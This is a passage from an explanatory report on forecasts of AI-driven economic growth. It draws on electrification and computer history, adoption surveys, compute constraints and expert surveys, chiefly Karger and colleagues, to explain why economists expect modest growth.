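*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, responds to a talk by Charles Jones and rejects his simulations. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040, somewhat above the figure in their March draft. The two sides largely share a model but disagree about how fast AI will progress, which the model cannot settle.

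Davidson and colleagues, who model feedback between research fields, similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, contrast this with the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, and of Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks in research. But the contrast is partly one of emphasis, since Jones and Tonetti's computer version also ends in explosive growth.

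The Davidson result depends heavily on the condition "fast enough." If software research automates itself quickly while experiments, clinical trials and construction do not, progress in those other areas could still be limited by how fast people work.

### Demand for human service

Some tasks might remain bottlenecks even if machines could do them well, because customers want a person to do them. Understanding AI gives the example of coffee, which machines already make very well, yet many people pay for a barista to operate one. Parents may also refuse to leave a small child with a robot, and the article argues that they would be right, since young children need affection to develop normally.

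Korinek told Understanding AI that if only humans could supply some goods, such as human connection, these would become relatively more expensive, as labour-intensive services already have. Rising incomes could strengthen this effect. AEI's *The end of work not yet maybe not ever* claims that people value the human touch more as they get richer, and mentions live music, personal trainers and carers for elderly parents. These examples show that some people will pay for services provided by humans, but not what share of their income people would spend on them if almost everything else were nearly free.

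Measured growth depends heavily on the share of spending that goes to human services. If machine-made goods and services grow by 20% a year and human services by 0.5%, the economy grows by about 18% when human services take 10% of spending, but by only about 2.5% when they take 90%. Real GDP weights each kind of output by current spending, so an economy could become far richer in goods and then have measured growth much like today's.

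A bottleneck of this kind would still leave room for a large one-time gain. Suppose 5% of tasks stayed human for good, machines did the rest for free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3. Output would rise to 3.6 times its original level if workers stayed in their current tasks, and to about 72 times if they all moved into the human ones. The second figure assumes that people would want to keep working. Basil Halperin, an economist and co-author of the Davidson paper, told Understanding AI that people would probably work much less with advanced AI because everything would be so cheap. That would reduce the supply of human services, which machines could not expand.

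## How long new technologies take to raise productivity

Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI could eventually add to output, but how soon the gains arrive depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use by firms and households. Suppose an insurance company buys AI software for all its staff. Some never open it. Others draft letters with it in half the time, but each letter still needs the same three approvals, so customers get their answers hardly any sooner. The company would gain far more by redesigning how it handles claims, which could take years. Adoption surveys mostly measure whether people use a tool, not whether firms have reorganised work around it.

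### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology that spread slowly in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The shafts turned all day, even when most machines were idle. If the engine or a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order suited the work better.

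Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, at first mostly to replace steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw on water power from a dam upriver, but the power still reached the looms through shafts and belts.

Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that individual motors let firms build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. Firms could also arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others. Devine considers the resulting gains in output more important than the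 energy savings.

These changes came decades after the first motors. The early figures for the motors' share of factory power come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later ones come from David and Wright. The last column is calculated from Devine's index of output per hour in manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour since the previous date |
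|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | |
| 1899 | about 5% | 1.4% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 1.2% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 5.6% |

Part of the delay came from the price of electricity. Large steam engines were at first cheaper to run than motors, and the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, according to David. It fell by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as regional utilities built large power stations. But David and Wright blame much of the slow start on manufacturers' reluctance to scrap factories that still worked when the savings from replacing them were uncertain. Some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

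The surge in the 1920s had other causes besides electrification. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour pushed firms to reorganise work just as electric motors made this easier. They also compare the United States with Britain, which electrified its factories later but faster and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. British manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, while the American rate exceeded 5% in the 1920s. Britain gained less despite electrifying faster, partly because its schools and employers had prepared fewer workers for the new factories.

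### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle the Solow paradox, and it deepened for some years. David reports that US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3% from 1950 to 1972.

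David sorts the explanations into three groups. The statistics could be missing the gains, enthusiasts could have oversold computers, or the gains could be real but slow to arrive. He prefers the last but thinks measurement problems also played a part. He also cites a simpler answer from the economist Daniel Sichel. Firms' stocks of computer hardware and software grew by about 15 to 17% a year between 1987 and 1993, but they were such a small part of the economy that they added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual output growth.

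Sichel's arithmetic explains why computers themselves added little, but not why firms gained so little from reorganising around them. David blames this partly on the personal computer, which reached individual desks without changing how departments worked together. Like the motors in the Taftville basement, it had to fit into the old system, and many firms used it mainly as a screen for their old mainframe. With support and training, owning one could cost a business ten times the purchase price. Writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and printer repairs.

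Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, during the information technology boom. In 2000 Solow told the *New York Times* that "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics", according to a reader's comment on Yoram's *Solow's computer age quote*. Some of the improvement occurred in the computer industry itself. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so rapid progress in chips raised that industry's measured productivity even if its customers gained little.

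David expected a recovery but warned against treating the comparison with electricity as a forecast. Firms can spend years on methods they later abandon, and a slow start does not guarantee a later surge. The two histories show that several disappointing years are weak evidence against a technology, but neither is evidence that AI will succeed.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to retrain their colleagues and redesign the work. Measured output falls to 90 units a year, and because the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new methods are worth the output given up to develop them, the firm is really producing as much as before, but national accounts mostly leave out assets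 of this kind.

In the third year all 100 workers return to production, and the new methods raise output to 115. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point. That gain overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the 20 worker-years the firm invested earlier. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

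Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled this effect and applied the model to US data on research, software and computer hardware. After adjusting for intangible investment that official statistics miss, they found that total factor productivity (TFP) was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. Most of the effect came from software. The effect of AI was small but growing, though their data end before generative AI came into wide use.

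Other evidence also suggests that firms hold assets of this kind. David cites studies in which firms that used many computers also spent more on training and reorganisation. Investors valued these firms at far more than their buildings and equipment were worth.

The J-curve is less convincing when people use it to explain away every disappointing year. Flat productivity could result from either a large hidden investment or a technology that does very little, and economists need data on training and reorganisation to tell which. The J-curve also does not make a low GDP forecast wrong. Forecasters predict the official figures, which may grow slowly for some years if AI is in its early, investment-heavy phase, even though firms are building something valuable.

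### How delay changes the growth rate

The table shows how much a 15% gain in output from AI adds to yearly growth, depending on how long the gain takes.

| Years until the full gain | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.47 |

An economist who expects a 15% productivity gain over thirty years predicts almost the same annual growth as one who expects a 5% gain over ten. Many disagreements about annual growth may be about how long the gains will take.

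Growth would also be less even than these averages, since adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then slow down. If AI spread from 5% to 95% of its eventual uses over thirty years along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, the 15% gain would add about 0.3 points a year in the first decade, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. A ten-year forecast made at the start would include only about a quarter of the gain.

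David points out that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after its adoption passes 50%. If the technology cuts costs by 30% and its adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the effect peaks when it accounts for about 54% of output. Factory motors passed 50% in about 1919, just before manufacturing productivity surged.

These calculations assume a fixed gain, but AI is improving as it spreads. By the time most firms have adopted it, the gain could be much larger than it first appeared, which would offset some of the delay. Rapid improvement can also slow adoption if a firm puts off an expensive reorganisation because it expects next year's system to need a different one.

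### How many firms and workers use AI

The best US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a representative sample of firms about their use of AI every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by the trade publication TechInformed.

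Earlier figures are not directly comparable because the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series shows a jump that comes partly from this change in wording. Adoption was already rising quickly under the old question, by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

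If the share of firms using AI kept rising by about three percentage points every five months, half of all firms would use it by the middle of 2030. If adoption followed an S-shaped curve, it would reach half sooner. Firms do not expect a sudden acceleration. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Firms' predictions used to be too optimistic, but recent ones have been close. In the last quarter of 2025, a little over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and about 21% did.

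Counting every firm equally understates AI's reach, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows that in August 2026, the share of firms using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest to more than a third of the largest. When Bonney and colleagues weight firms by number of employees, their estimate of this share rises from 18% to 32%.

Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. According to Allen, about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The two surveys cover different groups and ask different questions, but taken at face value they imply that some people use AI at work even though their firms do not report using it. An employee can start using a chatbot without telling anyone, which may save the employee time, but the firm has not reorganised anything.

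None of these figures measures how much work people do with AI. If 41% of workers used it for a tenth of their hours, a share chosen only for illustration, AI would be involved in about 4% of working time. Electric motors supplied a similar share of factory power, 5%, in 1899, twenty years before manufacturing productivity surged. A share of working hours is a fairer comparison with David's figures than a share of firms, because David measured the share of power that came from motors, not the share of factories that had them.

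### Power, chips and data centres

Firms can use only as much AI as the available computers can run. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes about technology and the economy, lists energy supply, chip manufacturing and data-centre capacity among the reasons why the growth forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues are modest. Power plants take years to build. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) add in *The Agentic Economy* that weak energy infrastructure will limit what a country can do with AI, even if its firms have adopted the software.

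A data centre needs chips, a building and a connection to the grid, and it cannot open until all three are ready. Spending more on chips does not open it sooner if the local utility cannot supply power for another four years. When computing is scarce, its price stays high and firms reserve AI for their most valuable tasks. Factories similarly delayed electrification while power was expensive.

These limits matter more for forecasts that require more AI. Acemoglu's estimate, in which AI affects less than 5% of the economy, requires relatively little computing power, while explosive growth would require an enormous amount. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the chips of early 2026 could in principle run 10 million virtual researchers. That number would have to double four times to match the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. This would take a little over three years at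 the recent pace, or eight years if shortages of power or chips stretched each doubling to two years.

Physical limits could therefore delay a boom by several years, but they do not by themselves explain a delay of several decades. They depend partly on politics. In the United States, large regional power networks grew quickly once utilities had largely escaped regulation by towns and cities, according to David and Wright. Britain set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By contrast, opposition to new data centres has already stopped some US projects.

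### Reasons AI could spread faster

Existing networks give people quick access to AI, but they do not speed up the reorganisation of firms. An office worker needs only a browser to use AI, whereas a factory owner who wanted electricity needed wiring, motors and a power supply. Individual use has spread quickly, with about 41% reporting that they used generative AI for work three years after ChatGPT's release. A mill owner could also replace a steam engine with a motor fairly quickly, but the large gains came only with new factories.

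On some measures, AI is also spreading faster than computers did. David, using estimates by Jorgenson and Stiroh, reports that computers provided only 0.56% of the services that US businesses obtained from their equipment in 1979, several years after the first microprocessors. The figure was 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Use of generative AI at work has grown much faster. The comparison favors AI, however, because the AI figures count people, including anyone who asks a chatbot one question, while the computer figures measure how much work machines do. The Census figures for firms show a less dramatic rise, from 18% to 21% in about five months. That is roughly 45% a year, slower than the 68% that Allen reports under the old question, though rounding and sampling error make both rates uncertain.

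The most important difference may be that AI could do some of the integration work itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, clean up old data, document procedures and train staff. If these jobs account for most of the cost of reorganising, the decades that electrification took are a poor guide to how long AI will take. AI would be less help where people have to agree on something, such as who is liable for a mistaken insurance decision, which managers lose their departments or what a regulator will accept. David's list of the changes that a general-purpose technology requires includes new laws and "habits of mind" as well as new skills and forms of organisation.

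New firms can avoid some of these obstacles. A company founded today has no old departments to dismantle, just as a manufacturer who built a new plant in the 1920s did not have to work around the old shafts. Established firms can also copy methods that others have worked out, as British factories did. Henry Ford sped up the spread of the assembly line by openly sharing how his plant worked.

If AI were already making integration much cheaper, firms would probably be adopting it faster than they had predicted, but up to the second quarter of 2026 adoption was about as fast as predicted. This is only a weak test, because the survey's main question would miss a change in how deeply firms use AI. An insurer would answer yes whether it used a chatbot to draft emails or had rebuilt its claims department around AI.

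## What economists forecast when told to assume rapid AI progress

An economist who predicts modest growth may think AI will stay limited, or may think firms will be slow to use even very capable AI. Most published forecasts do not separate these two beliefs. Karger and colleagues separated them by describing three levels that AI could reach by 2030, then asking respondents how likely each level was and how fast the US economy would grow if AI reached it. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects GDP to grow by 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s. Both figures are well above today's rate but far below explosive growth.

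### The three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Two of the paper's co-authors, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have also written about the conditions for explosive growth, so the paper was not written only by sceptics.

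In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, completes half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it completes almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots do the dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis go anywhere a human driver can.

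In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and runs a business as well as a competent chief executive. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

In the scenarios, a capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. This weakens one of Acemoglu's reasons for a low estimate, which is that automating many tasks would cost firms more than it would save them. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

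| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Median forecast, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, yet their unconditional growth forecast is barely above the 2.4% average from 2021 to 2025.

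The other groups expected more growth from rapid progress than the economists did. For 2045 to 2049, the median forecast was 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. The AI experts disagreed far more than the economists. A quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more and another quarter expected 3.1% or less, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts fell between 3.0% and 4.5%.

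Semafor reported that the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War. That description fits the AI experts' 5.3% forecast for rapid progress better than the economists' 3.5%, because US growth last averaged 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001. But with the slow population growth that CBO now expects, 3.5% GDP growth would raise output per person by about 3.2% a year, which is a large acceleration by the standards of the past 150 years.

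The 3.3% forecast for the late 2020s is weak evidence about what very capable AI would do. In the scenario, AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the assumed abilities, but the forecast covers 2025 to 2029, and 2025 was nearly over when the survey opened. If GDP grew by 2.2% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 3.3% over the five years. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is a better test, since firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt the technology by then.

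But Karger and colleagues did not ask about the years from 2030 to 2044. An economist who expects a large level effect could predict growth of 6% a year throughout the 2030s and a return to 3.5% by 2045. This economist's answers would match the median economist's, even though GDP would end up more than a quarter larger than on the path the researchers drew by joining the two periods with a straight line.

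### Why the overall forecast stays near 2.5%

An approximate average of the three scenarios shows how the economists' unconditional forecast can be so low. Multiplying each probability by the growth expected in that scenario gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The next table changes the inputs for the rapid scenario. When its probability rises, the other two probabilities shrink in proportion.

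| Assumption about the rapid scenario | Average yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|
| 14% likely, growth of 3.3% (the survey) | 2.5% |
| 50% likely, growth of 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Certain, growth of 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14% likely, growth of 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% likely, growth of 10% | 6.2% |
| 14% likely, growth of 30% | 6.2% |

Someone who is sure of rapid AI progress but accepts the economists' view of its effects should expect growth of 3.3%, slightly less than someone who gives rapid progress only a 14% chance but thinks it would bring 10% growth. Convincing economists that AI will improve quickly would therefore change their growth forecasts little unless they also changed their minds about its economic effects.

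The calculation combines average probabilities with median growth forecasts, which is not strictly correct. A more exact version would multiply each economist's probabilities by that economist's own forecasts and average the results. A few very high forecasts would raise that average, though they would hardly change a median.

Each respondent's unconditional forecast was also a median, meaning a figure that growth was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. An economist who sees a 10% chance of explosive growth can still give 2.5% as a median forecast. Respondents also gave a figure that they thought growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, and the median answer for the late 2040s was 5%. The typical economist in the survey therefore sees no more than a 10% chance of growth above 5%, and a smaller chance of explosive growth.

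### An economy in which most adults still work

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with about 62% now. Economists expect part of this fall even if progress is slow, in which case the forecast is 59.2%. With rapid progress, unemployment would be 6% and workers would receive 45% of national income, down from about 55%.

The economists expected the economy to keep much of its present structure even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Their forecast for labour's share of income, like the AI experts' 40%, is far above the near-zero share in most of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios.

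The economists' growth forecasts are broadly consistent with each other. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. That is about 1.5 percentage points above the recent rate, an increase more than twice what the IT boom added. Once investment has responded, TFP growth of 2.5% implies labour productivity growth of about 3.75%, close to the 4.0% they forecast. They expect GDP to grow by only 3.5%, which implies that total hours worked fall by about half a percent a year. These figures are separate medians, so they need not match exactly, but they suggest that a shrinking workforce offsets a little of the productivity gain.

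Slow adoption also explains part of the gap between capability and growth. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24.2% of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024, and with 62% in 2050. That would leave more than a third of work hours without generative AI two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks.

Hulten's formula gives a rough estimate of what such adoption could add. If AI assists with another 21% of work hours by 2030 and saves 27% of the labour cost each time, as Acemoglu assumes, his figure for labour's share of costs implies that TFP rises by about 3% over five years, or 0.6 percentage points a year. The economists' forecast for rapid progress implies a rise of about one point a year, which would require a saving of about 46%. They are therefore more optimistic than Acemoglu about how much AI saves, and far more optimistic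 about how much work it affects. This calculation leaves out robots and fully automated work, both of which the rapid scenario would allow.

### The reasons they gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. The researchers used one AI model to list the reasons, checked the list by hand, and had another model mark which responses gave each reason. Economists most often attributed modest growth to AI spreading slowly and unevenly. They often compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. In their summary of the paper, Karger and colleagues add that some economists expected smaller gains where human labour is a bottleneck. Others thought money spent on data centres and computing would not raise GDP until it had made firms more productive.

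Other reasons are forces that would slow growth whether or not AI improves, including trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. These help explain why the forecast for slow progress is only 2.0%, but not why rapid progress adds only 1.5 percentage points to it in the late 2040s, since the same forces apply in every scenario.

Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres. These constraints could slow growth before 2030 but do little to explain a forecast of 3.5% for the late 2040s. Some respondents doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so. This repeats the historical argument, which is weaker if AI can replace workers.

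In the rapid scenario, some economists thought AI could reduce growth through unrest, war or a mass exit from the workforce. A few mentioned threats to human survival. One respondent described a wider range of outcomes in both directions, since AI could speed up innovation but could also bring costly retooling and unreliable systems. For the late 2040s, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth after rapid progress would be below 1.0% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7.0%.

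The respondents with the highest growth forecasts (the top fifth for 2030) gave different reasons. Many expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh every obstacle. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, because they were unsure whether it would count economic activity in space or whether the United States would still exist.

A reader who commented on the summary thought 14% was too low a probability for rapid progress, and argued that economists treat AI as a way to speed up existing work. The reader said robots could eliminate the need for buildings, shift schedules and layers of management designed around people. Factory electrification suggests that such redesign brings large gains but takes decades, so the comment supports a large eventual effect more than a fast one.

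### Whether the dispute is about AI or about the economy

Forecasters can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the assumptions behind 14 published forecasts, which range from 0.07 extra percentage points of growth a year to 30% growth. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he concludes, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks economists differ much less about AI's present impact, how quickly it will spread, or how easily its services can replace human ones.

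Karger and colleagues tested this idea with their own respondents. For each respondent, they fitted one probability distribution to the forecasts for rapid progress and another to the unconditional forecasts. These two distributions and the probability the respondent gave to rapid progress imply a third distribution, for slow or moderate progress. They then pooled all the distributions and divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts. The table shows the result for economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030.

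| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for 16.1% of the variance, about fifty times the 0.3% that comes from disagreement about its capabilities. These shares correspond to typical differences between economists (standard deviations) of about 0.6 and less than 0.1 percentage points of growth. Among the AI experts, the shares are 14.3% for effects and 0.5% for capabilities.

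Disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only a small share of the disagreement about growth, partly because economists think the scenarios would lead to similar growth. In the survey, the lower and upper quartiles for the probability of rapid progress are 6.7% and 20%. If two economists at these quartiles both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points.

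The method can produce the opposite result. In an example in the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of around 2%. In this example, disagreement about capabilities accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for about 3%. The results would therefore have supported Cunningham's claim if the respondents had expected rapid progress to transform the economy.

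The researchers acknowledge that respondents could interpret the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines thinking tasks such as research with physical tasks such as housework, and two people may imagine different machines under the rapid scenario. Respondents could also differ about how far AI would exceed a scenario's minimum. The survey would count either difference as disagreement about economics, even though it concerns AI. The researchers think the problem is small, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

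The analysis also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave a full range of growth forecasts only for the rapid and unconditional cases. Economists disagree widely about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half of estimates running from 17% to 60%. The method counts the resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The combined scenario accounts for 10.5 of the 16.1 points. Since economists expect only 0.6 points more growth with moderate progress than with slow, one or two of the 10.5 points, at a rough estimate, should count as disagreement about AI instead. That would shrink the fifty-fold gap but not change the conclusion for this sample.

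The survey does not refute Cunningham's claim about published forecasts, because those forecasts are for machines with very different abilities. Korinek and Suh's 18% applies to an economy in which machines do everything, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points applies to recent AI models. Cunningham also quotes Ege Erdil, whose GATE model can produce 30% growth within ten years, as saying that he does not expect it that soon in the United States because his timeline is longer.

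But his compilation also contains evidence of disagreement about economics. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated that AI could raise output by 18% over ten years by making people 30% more productive at cognitive work, about 60% of the economy. Acemoglu uses a similar saving per task but applies it to only a thirteenth as much of the economy, because he estimates that a third as much work is exposed to AI and assumes that firms could profitably automate only 23% of the exposed tasks.

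That assumption is as much about costs and profits as about AI. Arnon uses the same 23%, as does an IMF study that forecasts AI will raise productivity in Europe by about 1% over five years. Three of the lowest forecasts therefore share a figure that Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

Published forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how capable AI will be and how the economy will respond. In the survey, most economists do not adopt the high forecasts even when they assume very capable AI. Their forecast for the rapid scenario is 3.5%, which suggests that low expectations of AI do not fully explain their scepticism.

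### How much the survey can show

The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 121, about 2.5%, are in the final sample. They had hoped to recruit 50 well-known economists, including Nobel laureates and some of the most cited authors, but only two took part. The researchers' summary describes the 69 economists in the sample as "leading economists", but 63% of them had never published in one of the profession's five top journals. The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited.

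The researchers gave more weight to groups that were under-represented by experience and continent, which changed the GDP forecasts by small to moderate amounts. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences such as a stronger interest in AI. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may well expect more from the technology than their colleagues do, in which case the profession is more sceptical than the survey suggests. Busy economists who ignored the invitation could also have had more extreme views in either direction.

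Respondents saw prominent charts of past growth beside the questions, and the researchers suggest that this may have kept the forecasts too close to historical rates. Because everyone saw the charts, the survey data can't be used to measure the effect, but a future survey could do so by hiding them from a random half of the respondents. The reminder that regulation and other obstacles could delay the use of AI may also have lowered the growth forecasts, since it drew attention to one side of the argument.

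The researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it hides how fast the most optimistic respondents expect the economy to grow. The AI experts' pooled distribution reaches the cap at its 90th percentile, and according to the paper, some experts forecast growth well above it. Forecasts of 12% and 30% look the same in the chart. The variance analysis also leaves out most of the disagreement between such forecasts, so it is least informative about the people who think explosive growth is likely.

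### Other surveys of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies and policy, included a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. Its sample of 231 experts, including 54 economists, is larger than the main survey's and differs from it.

| Group | Median probability of rapid progress | Growth with rapid progress, 2025–2029 | Growth with rapid progress, 2045–2049 |
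|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, main survey | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Economists, LEAP | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| AI experts, LEAP | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists, LEAP | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The median economist in LEAP thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the median economist in the main survey did, but both forecast 2.5% growth for 2025 to 2029 unconditionally. As the worked average suggests, a higher probability of rapid progress changes the forecast little when economists expect it to add only about a point of growth. For the late 2040s, the LEAP economists forecast half a point more growth than those in the main survey, both unconditionally and with rapid progress. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP surveyed its economists slightly later on average, so either could explain the difference.

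Computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower probability than the LEAP economists did, but expected it to bring two percentage points more growth in the late 2020s. A quarter of them forecast growth above 9% in that case. This is further evidence that the groups disagree about AI's economic effects as well as its future capabilities. It does not show which group is right, since computer scientists know more about the technology and economists know more about how firms and countries have responded to earlier technologies.

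In a later wave, from June and July 2026, the panel forecast growth for all advanced economies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In February the panel's median forecast for the United States in the late 2040s was also 5%, so the two waves show no clear change in view.

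The experts expected little extra growth in poorer countries, where the median forecast for 2050 was close to 6% even with rapid progress. These economies averaged nearly 6% growth in the 2000s and grew by 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, and that workers in poor countries would lose the path they have taken into more productive jobs. If the medians for rich and poorer countries were both right, the world economy would grow by between 5 and 6% a year, about a fifth of the rate Davidson calls explosive.

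The Clark Center put a less precise question to its panels of well-known economists in the United States and Europe. In the poll *AI and Growth*, it asked whether AI would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. With responses weighted by confidence, 46% of the US economists agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. Among the European economists, 44% agreed, 50% were uncertain and 6% disagreed.

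The Clark Center panels include far more prominent economists than the main survey attracted, and few rejected the idea of a substantial effect. But the question sets no threshold, and an economist could call a rise from 2% to 2.5% substantial, so the answers are compatible with the forecasts of one extra point or less. Acemoglu, a member of the US panel, commented that there was "huge uncertainty", that useful applications did not yet exist, and that complex organisations would need time to adopt them.

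## What the data since 2025 show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, and output per hour has risen faster since 2019 than in the decade before. AI could have contributed in two ways. Firms are spending heavily on data centres, which raises GDP for as long as the spending keeps increasing. Workers are also using AI to get more done, the lasting gain that most forecasts are about.

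### GDP and productivity in the official figures

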